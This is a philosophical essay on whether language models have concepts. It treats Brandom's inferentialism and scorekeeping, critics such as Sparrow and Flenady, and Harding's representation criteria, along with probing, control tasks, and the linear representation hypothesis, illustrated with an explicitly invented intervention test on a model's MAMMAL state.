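- A commitment is a claim that a speaker is answerable for, together with what follows from it.
- An entitlement is the right to make a claim, which a speaker can get from evidence, from reliable observation or from someone else who is entitled to it.
- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.
- Scorekeeping is the practice of tracking other people's commitments and entitlements and updating this record as they speak.

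*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that anyone who says that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to the claim that Paris is a city in France. A speaker can be committed to more than they are entitled to claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies this to language models that state a claim more strongly than their evidence allows. A reader may then take the claim as settled and reason from it.

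A trained parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red has no commitments in this sense, because it doesn't treat "that is red" as implying "that is colored" or as ruling out "that is green". In Sellars's terms, it labels things without describing them. Brandom also requires a connection to action. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire without understanding that this is a reason to leave doesn't grasp what the sentence means.

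### Keeping score of a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what kind of animal a whale shark is, and the chatbot wrongly replies that it is a whale. The user objects that whale sharks have gills. The chatbot may then retract its claim or defend it. The user's record of the conversation would look roughly like this:

| What has happened | What the user takes the chatbot to be committed to | Whether the user thinks it is entitled |
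|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has called the whale shark a whale | It is a whale, so it is a mammal and breathes air | Yes, since the user has no reason yet for doubt |
| The user has objected that it has gills | The same claims | Not until the chatbot answers the objection |
| The chatbot has retracted and called it a fish | It is a fish, so it is not a mammal | Yes, since the gills support this |
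| The chatbot has instead defended its claim by pointing to the word "whale" in the name | The original claims | No, since a name is poor evidence about lungs |

In the last case, the chatbot would still be answerable for a claim it had no right to make, which is why Brandom needs both commitment and entitlement. The record is also only one user's, and another user who believed that whale sharks were whales would have accepted the first answer and reasoned from it.

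All the entries in the table are the user's. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that in conversations with language models generally, the models' outputs lead people to keep score, while the models keep none themselves. But this chatbot could hardly have retracted at the right moment without keeping track of what the user said about gills and treating gills as evidence against its claim. Both are part of scorekeeping, and inferentialists disagree about whether the chatbot lacks anything else that scorekeeping requires.

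### The case against models

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't assert anything because machines can't be responsible for what they do. They take from Brandom the premise that a speaker who asserts something takes responsibility for it. In their view, a model's outputs are like the parrot's squawks and "lack conceptual content altogether". If a person observes that the outputs are reliable and vouches for them, that person has made the claim and must answer for it.

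They think responsibility requires the possibility of remorse and punishment, which requires an expressive face and body. Nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse or was only irritated by the consequences. But they say their conclusion follows from any view on which machines aren't moral agents.

The argument does not justify its step from moral responsibility to responsibility for reasons. A five-year-old who breaks a window is not fully responsible for the damage, but can still give a good answer when asked how they know that whales breathe air. A person who never felt remorse would presumably still have the concept WHALE. Sparrow and Flenady reply, in effect, that people judge claims morally too, for example when they punish a doctor for malpractice. That is true of some claims, but it doesn't show that a speaker who can't properly be punished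 has no concepts.

They also think ChatGPT's inability to stop at a red light counts against its having the concept RED, even though it could already report that red things are colored and can't be green. This objection about action applies to a chatbot that only writes text. A system that drives a car can stop at the light, so only the objection about responsibility would remain.

Another argument compares AI systems to thermometers and doesn't depend on punishment. People say that a thermometer "says" it is 22 degrees, but they know it hasn't claimed anything. More complicated instruments are easier to mistake for speakers. On this view, an instrument would have to take itself to owe other people reasons in order to make a claim, which current AI systems can't do, although future ones might. The comparison works well for software that recommends books but can't discuss them, and less well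 for a chatbot that responds when asked for its reasons.

The 2026 paper *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* relies more directly on the problem of following rules. According to Sambrotta's *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026), it argues that models conform to patterns without following rules. Brandom rejects what he calls "regularism", the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly, because it loses the difference between what people do and what is correct. He also rejects the view that people follow rules by consulting them, since they would need another rule for how to consult the first. He concludes that rules exist in practices where people treat what others do as right or wrong.

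The paper grants that chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and withdraw claims. It calls this a simulation of assertion, because the norms that models learn concern only which tokens tend to follow which. It also rejects the idea that chatbots make assertions on someone else's behalf, because usually no identifiable person is responsible for what they write.

The weak premise in this argument is that models learn only norms about tokens. It rests on inferring what a network has learned from its training objective, which is the redescription fallacy again. The distinction between following a rule and conforming to it is a much stronger premise, but it doesn't by itself show whether models follow rules or only conform to them. It is also hard to combine with appeals to what goes on inside a network. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, argues that following a rule isn't a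 matter of inner representations of any kind. If he is right, the statistical nature of a network's inner workings can't show that it isn't following rules.

### The case for models

Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness animals have, from sapience, the ability to understand and use concepts. Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026) takes an inferentialist approach to language models, and Sambrotta's commentary cites it as proposing that a system could have sapience alone.

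Inferentialism offers some support for this idea, because it defines commitment, entitlement and incompatibility without mentioning feelings or experience. If understanding WHALE consists in knowing what follows from calling something a whale, what would justify doing so and what it rules out, then a system that had mastered all this would understand WHALE even if it felt nothing. Brandom says that the "we" who are bound by reasons could include Martians. He has also treated the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse like a person, as a reasonable test of understanding.

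Marchettoni (2025) defends a similar standard in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*. He argues that a system belongs in the space of reasons if it can take part in exchanging them, even if it is a neural network of extreme complexity. He seems right about complexity, since we exchange reasons with friends without being able to follow what happens in their brains. But it is hard to say what taking part requires. For example, a chatbot that changed its answer whenever a user seemed displeased would be retracting claims without responding to reasons.

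Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examined this using a short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI companions. Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments, then asked the model to restate it in morally loaded terms and to suppose a research finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly take back what it had said. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools in our space of reasons and that models are "not yet unambiguous participants". One answer from one model can't support much more than that, but the test does examine what matters under Marchettoni's standard.

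In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's theory suits language models because it starts from linguistic practice and doesn't require them to have intentions. To illustrate how models depend on that practice, they imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". A model trained on the altered text would probably call apples rainbow-colored. They infer that truth, for a model, should be a matter of consensus between it and the people it interacts with.

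Consensus is too weak a standard for Brandom, who wants to allow that everyone could be wrong. If whale sharks were classed as whales throughout the training text and every rater agreed, a model that classed them as whales would match the consensus but still be mistaken. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge the problem that Brandom's theory is about whole propositions, while networks compute with continuous vectors. They leave open whether models are sapient. So they make a better case for describing models in inferentialist terms than for attributing concepts to them.

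### Whether feedback is correction

Arai and Tsugawa also propose that feedback training makes models subject to norms. The second model in that training, which learns to predict raters' rankings, is called the reward model. Its penalty for each pair of replies is:

```
penalty = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)
```

Here r₁ is the score of the reply that the rater preferred, r₂ is the score of the other reply, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the scores are 2 and 0, the penalty is about 0.13. If they are 0 and 2, the reward model has ranked the replies in the wrong order, and the penalty is about 2.13. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Arai and Tsugawa interpret the low scores as sanctions, which Brandom thinks are important in the origin of norms.

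The formula contains only the difference between two scores, with no separate term for truth or good reasoning, so a reply can lose because it is invalid or because it is rude. Raters will pass on norms of reasoning if they check arguments carefully, but not if they prefer confident replies.

Critics' deeper objection is that feedback training doesn't treat a model as answerable for what it says. When a parent corrects a child who calls a whale shark a whale, the parent treats the child as having made a claim and having to answer for it. Sambrotta argues in a commentary that this makes the correction part of a normative practice, whereas feedback training only adjusts a model to match statistical regularities. A rater comparing two replies needn't regard either as anyone's claim. Sambrotta also argues in a 2023 paper that machines can't appreciate punishments and rewards, so people can't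 hold them responsible in the way they hold each other responsible.

Sellars described a middle case between following a rule and merely conforming to one. He pointed out that a bee makes the turns in its dance because of the pattern they form, since evolution preserved the dance for what the whole pattern achieves, yet the bee needn't know any rule. Sellars thought children first learn language in a similar way. Their parents know how people ought to speak and train them until they speak that way, and the children only later grasp the norms themselves and correct others.

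Feedback training seems to fit the early part of this story. If raters reject bad arguments because they are bad, then a model later prefers good ones partly because people applied norms of reasoning, so its conformity to those norms is not merely accidental. This doesn't show that the model grasps the norms, but neither does a child's early training show that the child does. What matters is what the learner can do afterward. Arai and Tsugawa mention that some developers now have models rate other models' replies, which is a version of the teacher's job. These ratings would be good evidence that the models grasp the norms if they depended on the quality of the reasons and not, for example, on the length of the reply.

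### What it takes to be committed

Treating something as committed can't be enough to make it committed, because people can treat almost anything that way, as when a child scolds a doll for lying. Brandom's partial answer is that recognition must be mutual, which Sparrow and Flenady explain with chess. Thinking that I am a good chess player doesn't make me one. Others must recognize me as one, and I must recognize their judgment of chess. A doll doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't recognize anyone's judgment. A chatbot that accepts a well-supported correction and resists a bad one does something similar to recognizing the user's authority, though critics would say that it only simulates this.

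It is unclear what evidence could settle that disagreement. If good behavior in conversation isn't enough and inner workings are irrelevant, only the attitudes of other speakers are left, and these could change. Arai and Tsugawa borrow a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart between two views of a practice. Participants use its rules to judge what they and others do, while an outsider can describe the same behavior as a set of dispositions. The distinction explains how norms and dispositions can coexist, but not what makes a model a participant rather than a piece of equipment that participants use.

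A further problem is that a chatbot may retract its claim about whale sharks today and repeat it to someone else tomorrow, which would discredit a human witness. If "the model" means the trained network, the retraction changed nothing, because the weights stayed the same. The character in the chat did keep to its retraction, but only until the chat ended. A deployed system with stored notes might keep to it for longer.

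A model's forgetfulness, however, is a good reason not to treat it as a witness but a much weaker reason to deny that it has concepts. A person with severe amnesia may forget this morning's conversation about whales and still know what follows if something is a whale. To have the concept, a thinker needs a lasting grasp of such connections, but not a lasting commitment to each particular claim. In a language model, the weights could store that grasp while the transcript records the commitments of one conversation.

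The demand for responsibility also excludes infants and most or all animals. Brandom accepts this. He would say that a dog that barks at a stranger is sentient but not sapient, because it can't give a reason for barking. Many psychologists credit animals and infants with concepts, and anyone who agrees with them can't deny concepts to models simply because models don't undertake commitments.

Some philosophers put models in an intermediate position, like that of children who are beginning to speak, whose remarks are "proto-assertions". *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* rejects the comparison on the grounds that children partially grasp norms of inference, while models respond to a different kind of norm. This argument again depends on the claim that models have learned only about tokens. A better-founded objection is that adults expect a child to become a full participant and treat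 the child accordingly, while few people expect this of a chatbot.

### A cheaper norm

Some norms apply to things that can't be held responsible. A frog's fly detector has gone wrong when a bee triggers it, even though nobody blames the detector. Training could supply norms of this kind for a network's inferences, just as it may supply reference for its states. If training preserved a step from a network's state for whales to its state for mammals because that step produced good answers, the network is supposed to take the step and malfunctions when it doesn't. Role theorists could then distinguish what a network does from what it should do without appealing to scorekeepers.

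Kripke's sceptic would reply that training is finite too. A mechanism rewarded for its answers to sums below 1,000 succeeded at adding, but it succeeded equally at computing a function that matches addition below 1,000 and gives 5 from there on. The philosopher Ruth Millikan answered a similar problem with the example of hoverflies. A male hoverfly turns to intercept passing females, and many strange rules fit every turn that past males made. But Millikan argued that only the ordinary rule explains why those males caught up with females, so it is the rule that hoverflies are supposed to follow. Similarly, the mechanism was rewarded because its answers were the sums, and the function's values from 1,000 on played no part in that.

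This is a reasonable answer if explanations may leave out conditions that made no difference, as explanations in biology normally do. It doesn't fully meet Kripke's demand, because he also wanted a fact that would justify someone in answering 125. A person doing a sum can't cite natural selection as a reason for their answer. Brandom's norms do better on this point, since being entitled to a claim means having reasons for it.

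A community's norms are no better than an individual's dispositions at ruling out quus. A community has also done only finitely many sums and corrected only finitely many mistakes, so a sceptic can ask what makes its standard plus rather than quus. Brandom replies that norms can't be explained in terms of anything that isn't already normative. If this reply is good enough for people, Kripke's problem gives no special reason to deny concepts to models. Inferentialists who deny them would then have to rely on the claim that models can't undertake commitments.

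## What a test for a conceptual role would have to show

If a conceptual role is a pattern of causes and effects, experiments on a network could help show whether it has a concept such as MAMMAL. Some philosophers think such experiments are unnecessary, because a conversation with a chatbot already gives good evidence of what it can think.

### Whether to look inside

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers "Paris". They then argue that having some mental abilities means having others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it and therefore has beliefs. Answering is also an action, and actions are evidence of intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT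 is a full cognitive agent. It would then have concepts too, since nothing can believe that whales are mammals without the concepts WHALE and MAMMAL.

These connections are meant as evidence rather than definitions. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, that is good evidence that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. In the same way, Cappelen and Dever think the mere possibility of a mindless system that talks like a person is no reason to doubt that ChatGPT understands. They also think people are excellent at detecting minds, and would put the success rate well over 99 percent. But they support this figure with easy cases, such as people and refrigerators, so it is weak evidence of how well anyone can judge a system trained to write like a person.

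Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent. His best-known example is a machine that, as Millière and Buckner describe it, searches a giant database of all possible exchanges for whatever the user has typed and returns the matching reply. It might answer "yes" both to "Are whales mammals?" and to "Do whales have lungs?", but the two entries are unconnected, so an engineer could change one without changing the other.

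Nobody could build this machine. A keyboard with 30 keys allows 30¹⁰⁰⁰ different strings of 1,000 characters, and even the tiny fraction that made sense would be too many to store. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

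A role theorist does not have to settle whether the lookup machine is intelligent. Its answers about lungs and mammals do not depend on any shared internal state, so on a theory of conceptual roles it lacks the concept MAMMAL either way.

Role theorists should therefore follow Block about what a concept is, but they can agree with Cappelen and Dever that behavior is evidence. Millière and Buckner point out that language models write text that was not in their training data. Good answers are thus a sign of some internal organization beyond lookup, but they don't show which. A network with separate shortcuts from "whale" to lungs, to milk and to warm blood could answer ordinary questions about whales as well as a network in which all three answers depended on a single state for MAMMAL.

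A test can look inside a network without looking for a copy of the human brain. Block imagines Martians who behave just like us but have very different psychological mechanisms. For example, one species might reason directly with English sentences, while the other first translates them into a code that displays their logical form. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent because of such a difference. A role theorist can say the same about a network, provided that its states cause one another in the right pattern.

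There is also a practical reason to look inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that researchers can measure people's confidence by offering them bets, but that a model can't collect winnings and might not want them. However, researchers can read and change every number in a network and rerun it from the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little besides write text for their behavior to reveal stable beliefs. That is less true of current systems that carry out long tasks, but access to their internals is still just as useful.

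### Two objections to internal evidence

Cappelen and Dever argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing a mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker who usually builds sentences by quick shortcuts, which a grammar module in the speaker's brain occasionally checks and corrects. They think this speaker still follows the module's rules, although a scan during speech would find only shortcuts. Other people could even do the checking, and then the speaker's brain would contain no such module.

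Someone who thinks conceptual roles are a matter of norms could accept that a network has the concept MAMMAL if its answers fit the rules for using "mammal", even if it relies on shortcuts. This is harder to accept if a role consists of causes and effects. If shortcuts produce every answer the network gives about whales, then no state for MAMMAL helps to produce those answers, however well they fit the rules.

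Cappelen and Dever argue that internal evidence isn't sufficient, using the example of a network that identifies animals in pictures. Researchers find the image that most strongly activates one of its neurons, notice that the image looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognizes dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the researchers themselves supplied the label "dog snout". They compare this to discovering that a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina lights up whenever you think about Aristotle, which wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

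This is a good objection to labeling a state by its appearance, or only by what triggers it. But a role theorist can also check which inferences the network makes when it is in that state. If the state is the concept MAMMAL, the network should infer what follows from something's being a mammal.

### Five conditions

A state in a network could be a pattern across thousands of numbers, and need not be a single neuron. For it to have the role of MAMMAL, it would have to meet roughly these conditions:

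- The right inputs produce it. "Whale", "baleine" and "an animal that feeds its young on milk" should all do so, while "trout" should not.
- It leads to the right further states, such as those for lungs, milk and warm blood.
- It affects the output through those states. The network should say that a whale can drown because it has worked out that whales breathe air.
- One state does all this in many contexts, including quizzes, stories, translations and sentences about animals the network has not met before.
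- It can be wrong, as when the network treats a whale shark as a mammal.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and nobody has a principled list of the inferences that fix a concept like MAMMAL, so the conditions can't yield a sharp test. But they do show which experiments are relevant and how much each leaves open.

### Harding's criteria

The best-developed proposal for testing what a network represents is Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She divides a network at some layer. The earlier layers produce activations, and the later layers use them to perform a task. Her criteria for the activations representing a property are that they carry information about it, that the network uses that information in the task, and that they could misrepresent the property. She intends these criteria to suit several theories of representation, including conceptual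 role theories, and doesn't offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions.

To test for information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts the property. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is:

```
I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)
```

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose half the animals in a test are mammals, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's average penalty on new animals is 0.2 bits, the remaining uncertainty is at most about 0.2 bits, so the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits of information about whether an animal is a mammal.

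*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. Harding's measure is looser because it applies to many inputs at once, so activations can carry a lot of information about mammals and still lead to the wrong answer about whale sharks.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers remove it from the activations and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with 99 percent on "is" and 1 percent on "are". If researchers erase the information about whether the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move toward 50 percent each. Suppose the model instead puts 99 percent on "was" and 1 percent on "were". The output has changed, but the model still favors a singular verb,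 so the change isn't evidence that the researchers erased that information.

The change also has to leave other information intact. Erasing whether a noun is singular might scramble the network's analysis of the whole sentence, and the model would then choose the wrong verb for an unrelated reason. To check for this, researchers can train probes for other properties and see whether their predictions stay the same after the change. They can also compare the change's effect with the effect of random changes of the same size.

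Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may be representing "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation toward "noun" should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Millière and Buckner point out that this test needs an independent standard of correctness, such as the history of selection that they think gives a state its function. Otherwise, the experiment shows only that one event in the network caused another.

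Harding sets her standard by stipulating the task, so what a network represents is relative to that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful for explaining behavior. The objection is especially serious for concepts, because a network that represents MAMMAL when sorting animals but not when telling a story about a whale has something more limited than the concept.

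Her criteria cover three of the five conditions: the right inputs, an effect on output and the possibility of error. They don't require a state to lead to any particular further states. If the task is to name an animal's group, a state that did nothing except make the network write "mammal" in the right places could satisfy all three criteria. Her method can also test whether a state leads to further states, because researchers can change the state and see how probes for other properties respond in later layers.

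### From beliefs to concepts

Herrmann and Levinstein come closer to the missing conditions, although their subject is belief. They are looking for an internal mark that distinguishes sentences the network treats as true from those it treats as false. They propose four standards:

- Accuracy: where the network should know the answer, the sentences it marks as true are mostly true.
- Coherence: the marks are nearly consistent, don't depend on wording, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
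- Uniformity: researchers can read the mark in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
- Use: the network relies on the mark, as it would on a belief, in deciding what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and both accounts have a criterion called use. Herrmann and Levinstein think a separate criterion for misrepresentation is redundant, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Their other two criteria, coherence and uniformity, are closest to what a role theorist wants. Coherence concerns how a state fits with others, and uniformity concerns whether it stays the same across topics.

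Their example of use also fits a conceptual role. In it, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple when it is raining. Researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the state affected its advice in roughly the way a belief would. If the model merely stopped writing the word "umbrella", the evidence would be weaker.

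None of the standards is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein note that on any practical set of test sentences, being true coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to check online. Similarly, if a probe for MAMMAL is tested on dogs, cows, trout and herring, it may be detecting LIVES ON LAND instead. Adding whales and lizards would separate the two properties.

A concept also has to meet requirements that a belief doesn't. Believing that whales are mammals means taking a whole thought to be true. MAMMAL is only part of that thought and isn't true or false by itself. The same part occurs in "whales are not mammals", "are bats mammals?" and "suppose trout were mammals". A network's mark for truth should differ between a sentence and its denial, but its state for MAMMAL should be present in both. Uniformity also means something different for concepts, because a single mark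 for truth can serve sentences about any subject, whereas MAMMAL has to be distinct from FISH and able to combine with WHALE, BAT or TROUT.

Accuracy matters less for a concept, because someone can have MAMMAL and be wrong about which animals are mammals. But it still matters, because a state that responded to mammals no more often than to other animals would be a poor candidate for MAMMAL, whatever else it did.

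### An invented test for MAMMAL

Suppose researchers have found a state that appears whenever a model processes the name of a mammal. As the model reads "whale", they replace this state with the one that appears for fish, and then ask it some questions. The example is invented, and so are the results:

| Question about the whale | Normal answer | A result that supports a conceptual role | A result that doesn't |
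|---|---|---|---|
| Which group of animals does it belong to? | Mammals | Fish | Fish |
| Does it breathe with lungs or gills? | Lungs | Lungs | Lungs |
| Does it feed its young on milk? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it warm-blooded? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it have hair at any stage of life? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it more closely related to a dog or a tuna? | A dog | A tuna | A dog |

The name of the group changes in both results. In the supporting result, four of the five inferences also change, which suggests that the model was drawing them from the state the researchers replaced. In the other result, the state seems to control only the word "mammal".

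The answer about lungs stays the same even in the supporting result. This might be expected of a model trained on many descriptions of whales coming up for air, since it could give that answer without inferring it from MAMMAL. A person told that whales were fish might also still believe that they breathe air.

For the same reason, the negative result doesn't show that the model lacks MAMMAL. It may have learned each of these facts about whales separately. A better test would use an invented animal. The prompt could state that a velk is a mammal that lives in rivers, and researchers could then replace the state for MAMMAL at "velk". Velks don't appear in the training data, so the prompt is the model's only basis for inferring that they produce milk. If the model still outputs that velks produce milk after the replacement, either the state doesn't have the role of MAMMAL or the information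 is also stored elsewhere in the model.

The supporting result needs checks too. Replacing the state might only make fish-related words more likely, so that the model writes "gills" and "scales" more often without inferring anything. Researchers could ask both "Does it produce milk?" and "Is it unable to produce milk?" A model that draws inferences would change its answers to the two questions in opposite directions. They could also ask whether a whale lives in the sea and whether it is bigger than a car, since neither answer should change.

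A test would also have to show how the change reaches the output. Researchers could replace MAMMAL with FISH but restore the later state for milk to its original value. If the model then says that the whale produces milk but still says it is cold-blooded, each answer depends on its own intermediate step. If restoring the state for milk makes no difference, the change must have reached the answer about milk without going through that state.

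### What each position could accept

The same finding can be evidence for a concept on one view and irrelevant on another:

| Finding | What it would support | Who could accept it as evidence of a concept |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can tell from the activations which animals are mammals | The activations carry information about mammals | Weak evidence for those who think internal role is enough, and for those who think roles must reach the world |
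| Changing the state changes only the word "mammal" | The state controls a word | None of the four positions |
| Changing the state changes most of the five inferences and leaves unrelated answers alone | The state has part of the internal role of MAMMAL | Those who think internal role is enough; those who, like Block, think it is one of two factors |
| The same change has the same effects for new animals, in French and in stories | One state recurs in many thoughts | The same people, with more confidence |
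| Correcting the state corrects a whole group of wrong answers | The errors came from the state | The same people, and those who think training can supply norms, if it supplies a standard for this state |

No result of this kind could show that roles give concepts their content. Fodor and other critics deny that they do, and could still deny it if a network had a perfect role for MAMMAL. They might still treat the role as evidence that the network has the concept. Cappelen and Dever point out that even a radical follower of Fodor, who thinks a mental state could exist without any others, can expect the mental states of any creature we are likely to meet to be connected. But this evidence might be less reliable for networks than it is for people.

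Findings about a network's internal states also can't settle what those states refer to. In Block's version of the Twin Earth example, two teenagers are physically identical but think about different men called Michael Jackson. Those who think conceptual roles include relations to the world therefore need evidence from outside the network, about its training or the cameras and tools connected to it.

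Inferentialists differ more on whether such evidence matters. Someone who thinks training can supply norms can use evidence about which states training preserved and what those states do. Sambrotta, who denies that following a rule is a matter of inner representations, has no use for this evidence. Sparrow and Flenady hold that a network that passed every test in the table would still lack concepts, because it couldn't be held responsible for any of its answers.

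## What probing and linear representations show

A probe tests the first of the conditions for a conceptual role, which is that the right inputs produce the state. To build one for MAMMAL, researchers run sentences about animals through a network, save the activation h at each animal's name, and label each activation as a mammal's or not. They then fit a vector of weights w and a number b so that this probability is high for mammals and low for other animals:

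```
P(mammal | h) = σ(w·h + b)      where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)
```

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The probe is linear because it only multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results, so w is a direction in activation space. If the probe is accurate on animals it didn't train on, mammals tend to lie further along that direction than other animals.

### What the probe learns by itself

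A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. An activation at "whale" usually reveals that the word is "whale", so a probe with enough capacity can memorize a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word had a tag drawn at random from the same 45 tags. "Whale" might be a preposition wherever it appeared. Nothing in ELMo could correspond to such tags, so a probe had to memorize them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

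| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate, but it could learn nearly any labeling of the words, so its accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

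Selectivity is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure exactly how much the network contributed to a probe's accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language, because a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as on how much the probe can memorize.

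Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) test use somewhat more directly in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They took the directions that probes had found for 12 properties and measured how much of the sensitivity of the next-token loss lay along them, at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights. They compared the results with random directions and a control task. The sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. For the broad categories of nouns, it then fell while the probes stayed accurate. A probe's accuracy at the end of the model's training is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on the direction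 the probe found.

### A concept as a direction

Researchers call the idea that networks encode properties as directions the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made it precise for a network's last layer. They use "concept" for any factor in a text that can change while the others stay the same, such as whether the text is in English or French. This is broader than a constituent of thought. If λ(x) is the final activation for a text x and γ(y) is the output vector for a word y, the probability of the next word is:

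```
P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))
```

The contrast between male and female has a direction, d, if the differences between matched words all point the same way:

```
γ("queen") − γ("king") = α₁d
γ("woman") − γ("man")  = α₂d      with α₁ and α₂ positive
```

It follows that d also works as a probe. If the next word has to be "king" or "queen", the first formula gives:

```
ln[P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α₁ λ(x)·d
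```

Comparing two directions requires a way to measure angles, and training doesn't supply one. Suppose two words have the output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, and a text has the final activation (2, 3). The dot products of the activation with the word vectors, which determine the probabilities, are 2 and 3. If the second word's vector becomes (1, 1) and the activation becomes (2, 1), the dot products are still 2 and 3, but the angle between the word vectors is 45 degrees. The same kind of change works for a whole vocabulary and every text at once, so two networks can assign identical probabilities to every next word but differ in which words are close together.

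Park, Choe and Veitch therefore chose a measure on which factors that can vary independently, such as language and sex, are at right angles. They call it the causal inner product and estimate it with

```
⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v
```

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, they found a common direction for 26 of the 27 contrasts they tried. The exception was the contrast between a thing and one of its parts. Most pairs of directions were also nearly at right angles. Other choices of measure are possible, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

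### Hierarchies

MAMMAL isn't one side of a contrast like the one between king and queen. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the account to categories like this. Their vector for mammals, m, has the same positive product with the (rescaled) output vector of every word for a mammal, and a product of zero with every other word. "Dog" and "whale" therefore count equally as mammals. If a is the vector for animals and r the one for birds, they prove that:

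```
a·(m − a) = 0
a·(r − m) = 0
```

The second equation is there because making the next word more likely to be an animal should not favor birds over mammals. The vectors a = (1, 0, 0), m = (1, 1, 0) and r = (1, 0, 1), for example, satisfy both equations. Park and colleagues tested the predictions on Gemma 2B with 957 categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into kinds and subkinds. The predictions held approximately, with similar results for Llama 3 8B.

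This pattern looks like a geometric trace of the inference from MAMMAL to ANIMAL, but it also appears for categories that make no sense. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found it for nonsense categories and even for untrained output vectors. Suppose the vectors for "whale", "stapler" and "Tuesday" have length 1 and are at right angles, which is roughly what the rescaling does to most words. Let their average, c, represent a category containing all three, and let the vector for "whale", s, represent a subcategory. Then c·s = 1/3 and c·c = 1/3, so c·(s − c) = 0. The equation holds because one set of words contains the other, whether or not the sets make sense.

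Park replied with a new control, in which the vectors for a category and its subcategory come from different words. The right angles remained with the real output vectors but disappeared when those vectors were shuffled among the words. So the trained network's geometry reflects which categories fall under which.

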